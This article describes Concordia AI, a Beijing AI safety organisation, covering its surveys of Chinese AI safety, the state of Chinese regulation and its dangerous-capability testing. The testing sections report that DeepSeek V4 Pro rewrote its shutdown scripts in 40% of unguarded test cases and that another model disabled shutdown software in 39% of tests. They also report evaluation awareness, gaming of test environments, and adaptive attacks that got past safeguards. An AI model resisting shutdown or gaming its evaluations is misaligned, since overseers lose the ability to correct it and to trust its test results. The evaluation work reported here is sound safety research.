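# Concordia AI (安远AI): Brian Tse's AI safety and governance organisation in Beijing

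## Who runs Concordia AI and how it works

Concordia AI (安远AI) is a social enterprise in Beijing that works on the safety and governance of advanced artificial intelligence. Brian Tse founded it and is its chief executive. The staff write about Chinese AI safety for readers abroad, advise companies and policy bodies, test AI models for dangerous capabilities, and bring together Chinese and foreign researchers and officials. The organisation has a second office in Singapore.

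### The risks it deals with

Most of this work concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024), one of Concordia AI's regular surveys of the country, counts GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as frontier models, but not GPT-3. The frontier moves quickly, and all three models are now outdated. The survey also applies the term to narrow systems with dangerous abilities, such as models for bioengineering, but excludes lethal autonomous weapons to keep to non-military risks.

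People worry that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, meaning harm on a very large scale. This could come from weapons that an AI system helped to design, major cyberattacks, or loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Chinese officials are familiar with the idea of loss of control. At the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI, in 2023, China's ambassador Zhang Jun wanted mankind to keep "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments", according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #1* (2023).

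The Chinese phrase 人工智能安全 covers both AI safety and AI security. Zhou, Ng and Tse use "safety" for protection against the broadly harmful consequences of AI systems, such as accidents and misuse, and "security" for protection of the systems themselves against attack. Where a Chinese text leaves the sense open, they write "AI safety/security". When they looked at several Chinese industry associations with new projects on 安全, they found that the projects dealt mainly with content and data security. A Chinese body's announcement of work on 安全 may therefore refer to banned content or leaked data rather than to the risk of operators losing control of a model.

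Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone can download, run and modify the model. Examples include Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models and Moonshot AI's Kimi. American companies increasingly use these models; Airbnb runs its customer service agent on Qwen, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026). Developers normally add filters and instructions that block harmful use or behaviour, but anyone running a private copy can leave these off, and the developer cannot recall the copy. It therefore matters a good deal who examines such a model and when. In 2026, DeepSeek commissioned a third-party evaluation, which is testing by a body other than the developer, from Concordia AI.

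### From Concordia Consulting to Concordia AI

The organisation was previously called Concordia Consulting. The forum post *New report on the state of AI safety in China* still used that name for the publisher of the first survey, a document of about 160 pages from October 2023, although the newsletter had started under the name Concordia AI that year. Tse's official biographies don't give a founding year, but by June 2023 the group was established enough to co-host a full-day forum on AI safety and alignment (the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions and values) at the conference of the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute.

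A social enterprise sells goods or services but exists for a social purpose. Mainland China has no separate legal category for social enterprises at the national level, so those that obtain a certificate register as ordinary companies or as non-profits. Zhou, Ng and Tse call Concordia AI a certified social enterprise, and the only one in China that focuses on AI safety and governance, but they do not name the certifier or the form of registration in their note on the organisation. The word "certified" is therefore evidence of a declared purpose, but an outsider cannot tell from it who owns the organisation or whether it may distribute profits.

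In 2024 Concordia AI described its work as advising on AI safety and governance in China, building up the technical field there, and working on international cooperation. Its field-building included a fellowship programme on AI safety and alignment, which it calls the first in China. For Stanford University's DigiChina project, its staff led an English translation of a draft AI law written by Chinese scholars. They also run a website with translated essays by Chinese experts on AI risk, and maintain databases of Chinese governance documents and technical safety papers for other researchers.

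By November 2026 the menu on the organisation's website, as shown on the page for Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), listed research, convenings, consulting, policy and risk monitoring. Risk monitoring is the main addition, and covers a public platform where Concordia AI publishes its test results for frontier models. This has changed the organisation's position somewhat, because it once mostly described what Chinese developers were doing about safety and now also evaluates their models.

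The two offices' work overlaps. In an undated advertisement, *Research Manager/Researcher, International AI Governance*, Concordia AI sought someone for its Singapore office to write about the Chinese AI safety scene and about views from Singapore and Southeast Asia. The post also involved planning events on international coordination and supporting a collaboration with the AI Verify Foundation, which Singapore's government set up to promote AI testing. The post required reading and following professional Mandarin and spending at least half the year in Singapore. Concordia AI has since published a report on Singapore, listed in the show notes to *Chinese AI*, Cognitive Revolution's October 2025 podcast interview with Tse.

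Concordia AI does at least some of its technical risk research in Beijing. *Researcher, AI x Biosecurity*, a machine-written summary of a 2025 vacancy on an effective altruism jobs board, describes a post there for someone to develop threat models, which are detailed accounts of how AI could contribute to biological harm, and to study ways of reducing the danger. The researcher would also help with consulting and the organisation's forums, so research and paid advice are not strictly separated.

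### Brian Tse and the senior staff

Tse was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before moving into AI safety and governance, according to his contributor page for the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), *Brian TSE* (2025). He has been a senior adviser to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large American technology companies founded to discuss responsible practice. He has also served on the programme committees of AI safety workshops at three academic conferences and co-edited *Global Perspective on AI Governance*, a book from Tongji University Press. Bush China Foundation's *Brian Tse* adds that he has advised some of the world's leading AI firms and think tanks, but it doesn't name them.

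His present posts are on both sides of the divide that Concordia AI tries to bridge. He is a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that grew up in Oxford, and he sits on the steering committee of the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. In China, GovAI's *Brian Tse* lists him as:

- AI governance adviser to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), the large annual gathering in Shanghai
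- expert member of the safety committee of the AI Industry Alliance, an association of companies and research institutes
- specialist on AI at a national think tank under the China Association for Science and Technology, the party-led organisation of the country's scientists and engineers.

These positions give Tse a chance to be heard, but they do not show that anyone acted on what he said. Few people hold both a GovAI affiliation and an advisory role at WAIC, so foreign laboratories and Chinese officials would probably both find him a convenient person to talk to.

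Kwan Yee Ng leads the international side. Her duties include relations with the United Nations and the global AI safety summits, research on AI safety in China, and Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from different countries. Her page at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative (AIGI's *Kwan Yee Ng*) lists her as senior program manager; by November 2026 Maxwell described her as overseeing Concordia AI's international safety and governance work. Ng took a master's degree at Peking University as a Yenching Scholar. Bush China Foundation's *Kwan Yee Ng* also lists a research fellowship at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, followed by a period at Peking University with Wang Jisi, a leading Chinese scholar of relations with the United States. She contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, and wrote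 for an earlier edition.

Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad write most of Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. It began in 2023 and was planned to appear roughly every two weeks. The regular briefs had reached number 31 by the end of October 2026, an average closer to one every five weeks, though that autumn the pair were back to about two a month. Wagner and Lindblad also signed the announcement of the 2026 survey. Jason Zhou was first author of the survey's 2024 edition, with Ng and Tse. Weibing Wang and co-authors write up the model evaluations.

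Concordia AI often publishes without naming individual authors. But readers can trace the 2024 survey to three people and most newsletter briefs to two, so they can look into those people's expertise and previous jobs.

### Money and independence

In its first newsletter and again in 2024, Concordia AI said it was an independent institution, "not affiliated to or funded by any government or political group". In a conflict-of-interest statement, Zhou, Ng and Tse disclose that Concordia AI has received consulting fees from various companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and say that no financial dealings with these companies were related to the survey.

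The disclosure does not name any companies, give any sums, or mention grants or donations, so outsiders cannot tell from it what share of the budget the fees cover or who pays for the rest. The rest may be considerable, since the biosecurity vacancy carried a salary of US$76,000 to 108,000 and the newsletter, surveys and databases are free to read.

One named client is DeepSeek. Concordia AI states that DeepSeek commissioned the 2026 assessment, that the two agreed the payment in advance and independently of the outcome, and that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. Those terms are sensible, but they only address pressure on a single report, and a tester that hopes for a second contract still has a reason to please the client. Two years before the assessment, Zhou, Ng and Tse had written that DeepSeek's V2 model lacked concrete safety measures and that its technical paper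 discussed no tests against safety benchmarks. The commission could mean that DeepSeek took this criticism seriously, and it doesn't show that Concordia AI has become less critical, but the organisation now surveys an industry in which some of the companies are its customers.

Concordia AI's ties to the Chinese state come from its staff's policy advice and the seats Tse holds, listed above, at least two of which are in bodies close to the government or the party. This doesn't contradict the statement about funding. Zhou, Ng and Tse present these ties as a strength, because taking part in Chinese discussions puts them in an unusually good position to understand what is going on. That is fair, since foreign analysts who work from translated documents lack this access. But people who want to keep being invited have a motive to word criticism of officials gently. Concordia AI does express some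 criticism, though diplomatically. In its first newsletter, it wrote that the willingness of the Chinese "(or any)" government to act meaningfully on extreme risks remained to be seen.

### Its place among Chinese bodies

Concordia AI has no official powers, and the Chinese state has several bodies of its own working on AI safety. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory builds large models and publishes safety tests for them. One of its benchmarks, SALAD-Bench, includes questions on biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and critical infrastructure. Leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association around the French AI Action Summit in early 2025 and presented it as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). TC260, the cybersecurity committee of the national standards administration,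 issues more formal rules. It released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025, and version 3.0 was out by September 2026. It has also set up a working group solely for AI safety. *AI Safety in China #26* described this as a sign that the subject was rising on the committee's agenda and that national standards might now come faster.

The closest official counterpart to Concordia AI in testing is probably the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry. It evaluates models and in February 2026 extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks, so a Chinese developer can get an outside opinion on its model from a state tester. DeepSeek's decision to pay Concordia AI suggests that it saw some value in a tester that is not under a ministry and has readers in Washington and London, though the company may have had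 other reasons.

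## What the State of AI Safety in China reports found

Concordia AI has published four editions of its survey *The State of AI Safety in China*, in October 2023, May 2024, 2025 and July 2026. The first was meant to inform people abroad, who knew little about what China thought and did about AI safety, according to the summary reproduced in *New report on the state of AI safety in China*. The second was a deck of 107 slides on technical research, international and domestic governance, company practice, expert views and public opinion. It drew on papers, policy documents and officials' speeches, and Concordia AI put its lists of papers and research groups in a public database.

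Staff briefed more than a dozen organisations, including Google DeepMind and the Brookings Institution, on the first edition. Politico and the Chinese news site Sixth Tone covered that edition. The 2026 edition came out on 14 July with an interactive companion website.

Between editions of the reports, the newsletter *AI Safety in China* covers much of the same ground. Its longer items describe a document or event and give the authors' view of its implications under a separate heading, so readers can accept the description without accepting the interpretation. Wagner and Lindblad choose items for their relevance to safety, which could make the subject look more prominent in Chinese policy than it is, but they often report that a new measure changes little.

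### How Concordia AI counts papers

The best-known figure in the series is the number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety. For the 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, the authors collected papers and preprints (papers posted before peer review) from April 2023 to May 2024 to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. They kept only work on frontier models and left out studies of smaller ones. They then sorted the papers by subject:

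- alignment
- robustness, meaning resistance to attacks and disturbances
- "systemic safety", which covers wider dangers such as cyberattacks and scientific misuse
- monitoring, which includes testing models for dangerous abilities and interpretability, the study of what happens inside them.

Later figures come from EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), which draws on the July 2026 edition.

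| Period | Papers per month | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| About April to October 2023 | 6 | seven-month average |
| Six months to May 2024 | nearly 15 | six-month average |
| June 2025 | about 36 | count for the month |
| April 2026 | 57 | count for the month |

The last figure is almost four times the 2024 average. The increase is clear, but its size is less certain. A single month can be unusually busy, for instance before a conference deadline. EconoTimes does not give the selection rule behind the 2026 figures, and a looser reading of "frontier" or "substantial contribution" would raise the total without any extra research. Even under a fixed rule, the count would probably have grown somewhat. In 2023 many safety researchers still experimented on small models, and the rule excluded their papers. Large open-weight models have since become cheap and easy to use, so similar work by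 the same researchers would now be more likely to count.

Concordia AI changed its rule for key research groups between the first two editions. In 2024 a group qualified if one of its researchers was among the last two or three names on at least three of the papers, since those authors usually guide the work. This rule was much stricter than the one used in 2023, and the list shrank from 13 groups to 11 while output grew. The 2026 edition lists 28. If the threshold is still three papers, it has become easier to meet, because the 2024 dataset held roughly 130 papers, whereas the recent monthly counts imply something like 550 a year.

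The papers are also more varied than the label suggests. Some in the 2024 dataset bear fairly directly on frontier risks, such as Tianjin University's tests for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness" in language models, and work on backdoor attacks against shopping agents by researchers at Peking University and WeChat. But the dataset also included studies of watermarking and deepfake detection, and a Shanghai AI Laboratory benchmark that tests models for Chinese values such as harmony. Not all the work took place in Chinese institutions. The list of key groups included Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia, and ByteDance's entry was based on work by researchers in the United States.

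So the count is decent evidence that many more Chinese researchers now work on the safety of large models, but it reveals little about how good the work is or whether any developer uses it. In the 2024 report, Concordia AI tried to judge quality by the senior researchers' honours. It found that 8 of the 11 groups had someone with either a best-paper award or nomination at a major conference or a place among the most cited 2% of their field. It acknowledged that these measures were incomplete and lagged behind current work.

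Twenty of the 28 groups in the 2026 edition are at universities, and Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about one paper in ten. Independent researchers have much less support. According to EconoTimes, Nick Corvino wrote in an October 2026 essay for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, that they had "basically no money" and few full-time jobs to go to. Chinese charities' donation figures have a category for scientific research but none for AI safety, so they don't show how much is donated to it.

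### Binding rules and voluntary standards

China regulates AI more heavily than a reader of American debates might expect, but most of its binding rules concern the everyday effects of AI products. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. In 2026 the government added binding rules on ethics review and on AI companions, including a ban on AI partners for minors (*China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*). A new AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law was worded more generally, but it created no new legal requirements, according to *AI Safety in China #23*.

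China still has no comprehensive AI law. *The State of AI Safety in China* describes drafts by groups of scholars that would have set up special oversight of foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses) and required artificial general intelligence to follow human values. A third expert draft appeared in 2026. The drafts show what some Chinese lawyers want, but companies don't have to obey them.

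Catastrophic risks appear mainly in frameworks and standards, which are largely voluntary. The most important body here is the standards committee TC260. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs its AI safety group, and his deputies include people from the Ministry of Public Security's research institute and the national computer emergency team. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise each other's test results, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. TC260's priorities for the year included agent safety and guardrails, as well as personal data protection and the security of humanlike chatbots.

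An official report on AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, deals mostly with leaked data, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. It also proposes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which Concordia AI, in its newsletter, takes as a sign of "some concern" about loss of control. The report proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. The first to appear will probably be a general security framework.

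Other official work gives little attention to catastrophic risk. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that a state-led safety benchmark begun in July 2026 addresses data leaks and hallucinations, in which a model makes things up. An emergency-response standard covered by *AI Safety in China #23* barely mentions frontier risks.

A voluntary standard can still matter, because Chinese regulators often refer to standards when they decide whether a company has met a vague legal duty, and companies like to prepare early. But a developer that ignores a standard on biological misuse or loss of control breaks no law until a regulator uses the standard in this way.

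### Companies, experts and official positions

Chinese developers have begun to take specific precautions, though unevenly. Headlines listed by Concordia AI show that the newsletter's autumn 2026 issues covered a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, DeepSeek's efforts to stop its agents from gaming the scores they are trained on, and Moonshot's attempt to limit the hacking abilities of its Kimi model.

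A year earlier, a major state-affiliated think tank had tested models that write code and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. The think tank accepted that artificial general intelligence could escape human control, but ranked the problem medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term. Other prominent figures are more worried about extreme risks. At the 2025 WAIC, the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

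Chinese leaders' international statements on AI safety tend to go further than China's domestic law. At Davos in January 2024, Premier Li Qiang spoke of red lines that AI must not cross. China signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI safety summit, committing itself to continued research on frontier AI safety. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at WAIC in 2025, had detailed safety proposals, but Concordia AI noted that it was unclear how anyone would carry them out. By September 2026 these concerns had spread from diplomats to China's AI regulator, which was warning about loss of control and the use of AI in biology.

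### Tse's essay in Time and the case against it

In August 2025 Tse published an essay in *Time* called *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* He rejected as false and dangerous an argument he saw in American policy and technology circles, that the United States would lose the AI race if it cared about safety because China doesn't. Tse argued that Chinese leaders see safety as a condition of moving fast. He quoted a Davos speech by Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven top leaders, who compared AI to a car that nobody can safely accelerate without control of the brakes.

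Tse cited as evidence compulsory assessments before generative AI services launch, the removal of more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products, and a national emergency plan that lists AI alongside epidemics and cyberattacks. He also cited a surge in national standards and Concordia AI's own finding that the number of frontier safety papers had more than doubled in a year.

These facts show that China is acting on AI safety, but they are weaker evidence that it is addressing catastrophic risk. The product removals came from a campaign that largely targeted deepfake tools, unregistered services and missing labels on AI-generated content. The pre-launch assessments also focus heavily on what a model may say. The emergency plan and the papers are more relevant to Tse's point, but including a danger in a plan does not necessarily prepare officials for it, and most of the papers come from universities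 rather than the companies that build the models.

The best evidence against Tse is about company disclosure. SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 of them. Only 31, or 3.6%, had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Timing matters a great deal for open-weight models because developers can't recall them after a bad result.

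The percentage somewhat exaggerates the problem. The companies averaged about 95 releases each, so many must be minor models, few of which would need a test for help with bioweapons. But nine results published by launch average one per company in more than five years, and all of these companies have released more than one important model. The article has no equivalent figure for American developers, so it can't show how much further behind the Chinese companies are. It also can't show how much the Chinese companies tested, since they may have kept results private.

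Tse's supporters could reasonably stress that last point. Chinese law already requires assessments, but companies don't have to publish the results. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) also invites companies to register for its own safety tests, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A developer that publishes nothing may therefore have done more than outsiders can see. But unpublished tests can't reassure people in other countries, and Tse is addressing Americans who need a reason to trust Chinese developers.

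Another objection concerns the meaning of "safety". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) welcomes dialogue on catastrophic risks but argues that parts of the official Chinese idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Official tests include questions on "core socialist values", so a model can fail by discussing politics too freely. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, adds that the Communist Party's control of information is built into Chinese models and remains when people abroad adopt them. On this view, a stricter Chinese safety regime could make some users worse off.

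I would not try to answer this by pretending that censorship is a small part of the system.

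## How Concordia AI tests models for dangerous capabilities

Concordia AI tests whether AI models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, manipulate people, or escape human control. The risk areas it tests do not include political content. In 2025 it set out how developers should judge these dangers in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which it wrote with Shanghai AI Laboratory.

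### The framework's red and yellow lines

For each kind of risk, the framework has two thresholds. A red line marks a level of risk that nobody should accept, and a yellow line below it is an early warning. The two lines create three zones:

- In the green zone, a developer can release the model routinely but should keep monitoring it.
- In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen its protections and control who can use the model.
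- In the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

The yellow line gives a developer time to add protections before its only option is to stop. Deciding which test result counts as crossing a line is harder. A high score on questions about viruses, for example, doesn't show that a novice could make one with the model's help. Version 2.0 of the framework defines five types of red line by where the model is deployed, who might cause the harm and what the model enables them to do, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网. A model can therefore be acceptable behind a company's filters but too dangerous to offer as a download.

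The Shanghai laboratory produced the two technical reports that people sometimes credit to Concordia AI. The *Publications* list of its safety group, AI45Lab, has separate entries for the framework and for the reports that apply it. The first report, from July 2025, covered seven areas, including self-replication and collusion between AI systems, and placed every recent frontier model it covered in the green or yellow zone. The updated report, F1.5, which AI45Lab calls an incremental revision, came out in February 2026 and added 17 complex hacking scenarios. The researchers also found that models could become dishonest across unrelated subjects when only 1–5% of the data was contaminated.

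The finding that no model had crossed a red line is reassuring only if the red lines are set in the right place. Shanghai AI Laboratory builds large models itself, so it has an interest in where the lines are set.

### How the monitoring platform scores a model

Concordia AI regularly publishes its own measurements on the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covered four domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

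The testers first measure what a model can do in a domain, mostly with benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) that other researchers designed. In biology, the tasks include finding mistakes in laboratory procedures and interpreting DNA and protein sequences. In the first report, GPT-5 scored 71.5 on the sequence questions, compared with 79 for human experts. Results like these make up the model's capability score.

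A separate set of tests produces the safety score. Some measure how often the model refuses harmful requests, and others measure how well it resists users' attempts to get round those refusals. Many models did badly on these tests. On one set of dangerous biology questions, only 15% of the models refused more than 80% of the questions, while 35% refused less than 20%.

Concordia AI's tests for loss of control include one for honesty, because a dishonest model might misreport its abilities or actions. Only four models scored above 80 out of 100. Honesty is an indirect measure of this risk, though, because a model that lies in a test may be unable to escape control. The loss-of-control scores are therefore probably less reliable than those for biology or hacking.

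Concordia AI then combines the two scores into a Risk Index for each domain. A model gets a high index if it is capable and poorly protected. In a simple made-up version, the index could be the capability score multiplied by the percentage by which safety falls short of 100. A model with 60 for capability and 80 for safety would get 60 × 20%, or 12. Raising only its capability, to 78, would raise the index to 15.6. If its safety fell to 40 instead, the index would triple to 36. Concordia AI's actual rule may weigh the scores differently, but any index of this kind can be very sensitive to the safety tests.

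This also explains why the most capable models do not necessarily look the most dangerous. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families had consistently low indices in the first report because their safety scores were high. Counting safety scores this way is sensible for models that people can only use through the developer's service. But users can alter an open-weight model to make it less likely to refuse, so the same safety score indicates less protection.

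### What the trend figures mean

In the first report, Concordia AI found that the highest Risk Index had risen over the previous year in all four domains:

| Domain | Rise in the highest Risk Index |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 31% |
| Biological risks | 38% |
| Chemical risks | 17% |
| Loss of control | 50% |

These figures track the highest index that any model had reached so far, so they cannot fall even if every new model is safer than the last, and a single careless developer can raise them. Among individual model families, the index rose early and then fell for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax in the three misuse domains, but it rose sharply for xAI's Grok in loss of control and for Tencent's Hunyuan in biology.

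The underlying capabilities grew quickly. The best score on a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities rose from 55.4 to 91.7 in a year. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were much more capable than other models but about equally safe, so their indices were higher.

In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that misuse safeguards were improving in the first quarter of that year while loss-of-control safety stagnated. This is plausible because developers know fairly well how to train a model to refuse a request for help with a weapon, but loss of control often involves no harmful request to refuse. Instead, the user asks for something ordinary and the model does it in a way that nobody wanted.

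The platform's second version came out at WAIC on 19 July 2026. In August, Concordia AI announced that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. This increase was much larger than the earlier rises of 17% to 50% in a year, and it coincided with the new version of the platform.

Some of the jump is surely real, since models became much more capable in the first half of 2026. But a new version can also have harder safety tests, more realistic tasks or a different scale, and as the made-up example shows, a harder safety test could triple an index without any change in the model. Running the same older models through both versions would help separate the two causes. If their indices also rose severalfold, most of the jump came from the tests. Without that comparison, the August figure is not a reliable growth rate, and the old and new results should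 not be joined into one line on a graph. The crossed threshold may be more informative, because it concerns how models do on the current tests rather than how fast they improved.

### The assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The platform compares many models on the same tests. In November 2026 Concordia AI published a much more detailed study of one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, an open-weight model released on 13 August. DeepSeek paid for the study. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results, and Tse was one of the five authors.

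The testers compared the model with its predecessor from April and with three rivals: GLM 5.3 from Z.AI, Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI and GPT 5.6 Sol from OpenAI. They used the platform's four domains and added harmful manipulation. They tested the model with and without guardrails, which are the filters and instructions that the provider adds. The results without guardrails matter most for anyone who downloads the model.

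Concordia AI found that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and best proprietary models in all five domains. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had earlier estimated that the April version was about eight months behind the frontier in general capability. CAISI tested a different version and measured something slightly different, but its result makes Concordia AI's finding easier to believe.

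The model was behind the frontier but still had some dangerous capabilities. It could help users find and exploit software vulnerabilities but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some benchmarks, and Concordia AI thought it might make certain laboratory tasks easier for people without the relevant knowledge. It also had considerable chemistry knowledge, but other models did better on the hardest reasoning and on hazardous compounds.

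The new version was worse than its predecessor at covertly manipulating people, because its attempts were easier to spot. It also avoided persuading people on harmful topics much more often than its predecessor did, but still clearly less often than the rival models.

In the loss-of-control tests, the model showed only limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act in secret over long periods, but its handling of shutdown scripts made headlines. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, describes how testers put the model in a working environment with a script that would switch it off after a task. Without guardrails, the model rewrote such scripts in 40% of the relevant cases. In one case it changed the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and carried on working. With guardrails, it rewrote them in 12%.

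Guardrails therefore cut shutdown resistance by 70%, a large reduction for something a provider can add without retraining the model. But the model still resisted in 12% of cases, which is too often for a shutdown control to be reliable. The testers built these situations to see whether the model would resist, so the 40% rate without guardrails shouldn't be read as the rate in ordinary use.

Concordia AI also tested the model against attackers who adapted to its defences. Safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the domain. Guardrails raised the scores by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. Every domain had lost about 40 points or more, so the smallest gain made up less than half of the loss. FAR.AI, an American research group, had already called V4 Pro's safeguards brittle, according to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could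 escape control*.

With guardrails on, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. A company that runs its own copy therefore faces quite different risks from one that uses it through a well-guarded service. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) highlighted this difference for firms that prefer to host their own models, often to keep their data in-house. These firms have to supply and test the guardrails themselves.

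### How far to trust the DeepSeek results

DeepSeek's payment is probably not the most serious reason for doubt, though it is the most obvious. Concordia AI's fee was fixed in advance, DeepSeek had no veto, and the published result embarrassed DeepSeek. A paying client can still influence a study by choosing which model to submit and when, but that would not easily explain the 40% figure.

Fangcun AI, a separate Beijing organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University, found a similar result when it tested another DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash-1017. According to AsiaOne's version of an October 2026 Reuters report, *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. Fangcun said that it had received no money, computing resources or special access from DeepSeek.

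The models and tests were different, so the closeness of 39% and 40% is a coincidence. But two groups, only one of them paid by DeepSeek, found similar behaviour. Fangcun also found that the rate fell to 2% when it explicitly told the model to allow shutdown. This suggests that the model was not determined to survive no matter what, and may have treated the shutdown as an obstacle to its work. Concordia AI's researchers also warned against inferring intention from their model's behaviour.

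The more serious difficulty is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested. Concordia AI saw this often in its shutdown tests, in 80% of unguarded runs according to Faisal. It is hard to know which way this biases the result. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, in which case the real rate of resistance would be above 40%, or it may treat the situation as a puzzle with no consequences, in which case the real rate would be lower. Fangcun's study had the same problem, so it can't settle the matter. Concordia AI presents the shutdown result as an early warning, which seems about right.

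The model also tended to search for answers directly or exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem, which could make it look more capable than it is. Concordia AI checked the records for such behaviour and found few exact shortcuts. It also checked whether benchmark questions might have leaked into the model's training data. It published these concerns alongside the results, which makes the study more trustworthy than scores alone. However, the public summary does not give the number of shutdown cases, and the 40% figure would be much less reliable if there were only a few.

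Concordia AI tested models only through an API, which lets testers send requests to a model and receive its answers without seeing its inner workings. This kept DeepSeek out of the testing, but it was a strange limit for an open-weight model, because a determined user could modify a downloaded copy, and tests of the original can't show how dangerous that copy would be. The unguarded results may therefore understate the danger in the worst cases.

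The assessment was also less useful because Concordia AI published it on 25 November, 15 weeks after the model's release. The findings could still help users choose guardrails and help DeepSeek with its next model. Tencent did better with its Hy4 model, which the firms Alice and Fangcun AI tested before release, according to Stan. But very few Chinese releases have any published safety results of their own, so a late assessment was better than the usual practice.

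As evidence of its expertise, Concordia AI says the European AI Office chose it in 2026 as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on what to require of outside evaluators. The office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI, looked for experience in evaluating such models and their risks. Its choice shows that European officials took Concordia AI seriously as a tester, but does not establish that Concordia AI meets the requirements discussed.

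### DeepSeek's release policy

On 3 December 2026, about a week after the assessment, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), online services and open-weight releases would need separate approvals, so a model that was safe enough for DeepSeek's website might not be available to download. If DeepSeek intended to release a model openly, it would test the model without the guardrails of its online service.

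The policy has three levels, which depend on how a model compares with others in each risk domain:

- L1 is for models below the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can release their weights after a routine evaluation.
- L2 is for models that match or beat the strongest open-weight model but remain below the frontier. They need a red-line analysis before DeepSeek decides.
- L3 is for models that match or beat the frontier. DeepSeek will not release their weights unless the analysis shows an adequate margin of safety below the red line.

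For the red lines, DeepSeek refers to version 2.0 of the framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, the clearest sign so far that the framework has influenced a leading developer. But DeepSeek would apply the lines itself. According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, an ethics committee of at least seven people from the company's own departments supervises the policy. The record of the safety margin for an L3 model would also be internal.

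Under these levels, V4 Pro 0813 would probably have counted as L1 and been released after a routine evaluation, despite its weak defences and its shutdown results, because Concordia AI found it less capable than the best open-weight models in every domain. DeepSeek could reasonably reply that releasing a single weaker model adds little danger when people can already download a stronger one. But if every developer reasons this way, each new open-weight model raises the capability level that the next one may reach without a red-line analysis.

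It is also unclear whether the policy is still in force. By 4 December, DeepSeek had removed the document from its website, so 观察者网 had to rely on copies users had saved.

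## International dialogue and the leaders' views on catastrophic risk

Concordia AI also shares its findings abroad and brings Chinese and foreign experts together. Much of this is unofficial, or Track II, dialogue. Track 1.5 dialogue includes officials attending in a private capacity, and Track I dialogue takes place between governments.

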